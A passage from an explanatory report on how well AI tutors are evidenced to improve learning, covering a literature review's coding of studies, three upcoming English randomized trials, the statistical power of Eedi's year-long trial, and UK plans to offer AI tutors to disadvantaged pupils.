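These figures mean that at least 43 of the 88 studies judged the teaching without measuring any such outcome. The 38.6% also overstates how many tested learning, since a task outcome can be a problem that the student solved with help. Tests of transfer or delayed retention were much rarer. Only nine studies (10.2%) covered the whole process of estimating what the student knew, choosing help to suit her, and measuring an outcome.

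The percentages describe the papers Adak and colleagues chose to code. The goal of many of those papers was only to build a better model, which is useful work even without a school trial. However, StudentBench found clear differences in expert ratings but nearly equal learning gains, so a literature made up mostly of ratings can't show which tutors teach best.

### Evidence on its way

On November 27, 2026, the Education Endowment Foundation, which commissioned the trial of Maths-Whizz, announced three randomized trials that will run in England in spring and summer 2027.

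| Research team | Lessons | Comparison | Test | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verian | Year 9 mathematics homework for six weeks | Google Gemini's guided learning mode against usual homework support | Assessment in class | Up to 51 |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Year 10 science revision | Guided AI, standard AI and revision without AI | Unaided, one to two weeks later | Up to 63 |
| University of Leeds and partners | Year 9 biology | Learning with and without AI tools | Learning, and retention about three weeks later | Up to 20 |

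The science trial has the most informative design, because it compares guided AI with both ordinary AI and no AI. The Leeds trial will also examine how well pupils judge when to leave a task to AI. None of the three trials lasts a school year, so they will provide little evidence on whether small gains build up.

Eedi's 2026–27 trial lasts a school year. The public registration of *Bridging the Gap* describes 28 schools, in which researchers randomly chose one or two of the three youngest year groups to use the platform. The registration gives a planned sample of 15,000 students, while J-PAL's page for the study gives about 5,900.

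According to the registration, the trial can reliably detect an effect on Star Maths only if it is at least 0.17 to 0.24 SD, depending on the assumptions. Even on the most favorable assumptions, the trial would need more than 600 year groups to detect an effect of 0.06 SD, the size of the effect of a school year with Khanmigo and Khan Academy. It has 84. A result showing no detectable effect would therefore not rule out the most likely effects. A positive result would not show that the AI caused the improvement, because the treatment also includes diagnostic questions, human tutors on request and emails of advice to teachers, while the other year groups continue their usual teaching.

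Tes reported on December 1, 2026, that the UK government already plans to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged students, although researchers call the evidence "lacking". One argument for going ahead is that many of these students would otherwise have no tutor, and the GRE participants learned more from an hour with an AI tutor than from an hour of unrelated videos. But Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI narrows or widens gaps between students, and results from the Education Endowment Foundation's trials, which focus on disadvantaged pupils, won't be available before the middle of 2027.

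If the government introduces the tutors in stages, it could choose by lottery which schools get them first. Pupils in England already take GCSE exams at 16, under supervision and without AI, so comparing those schools with the rest would require no new test.
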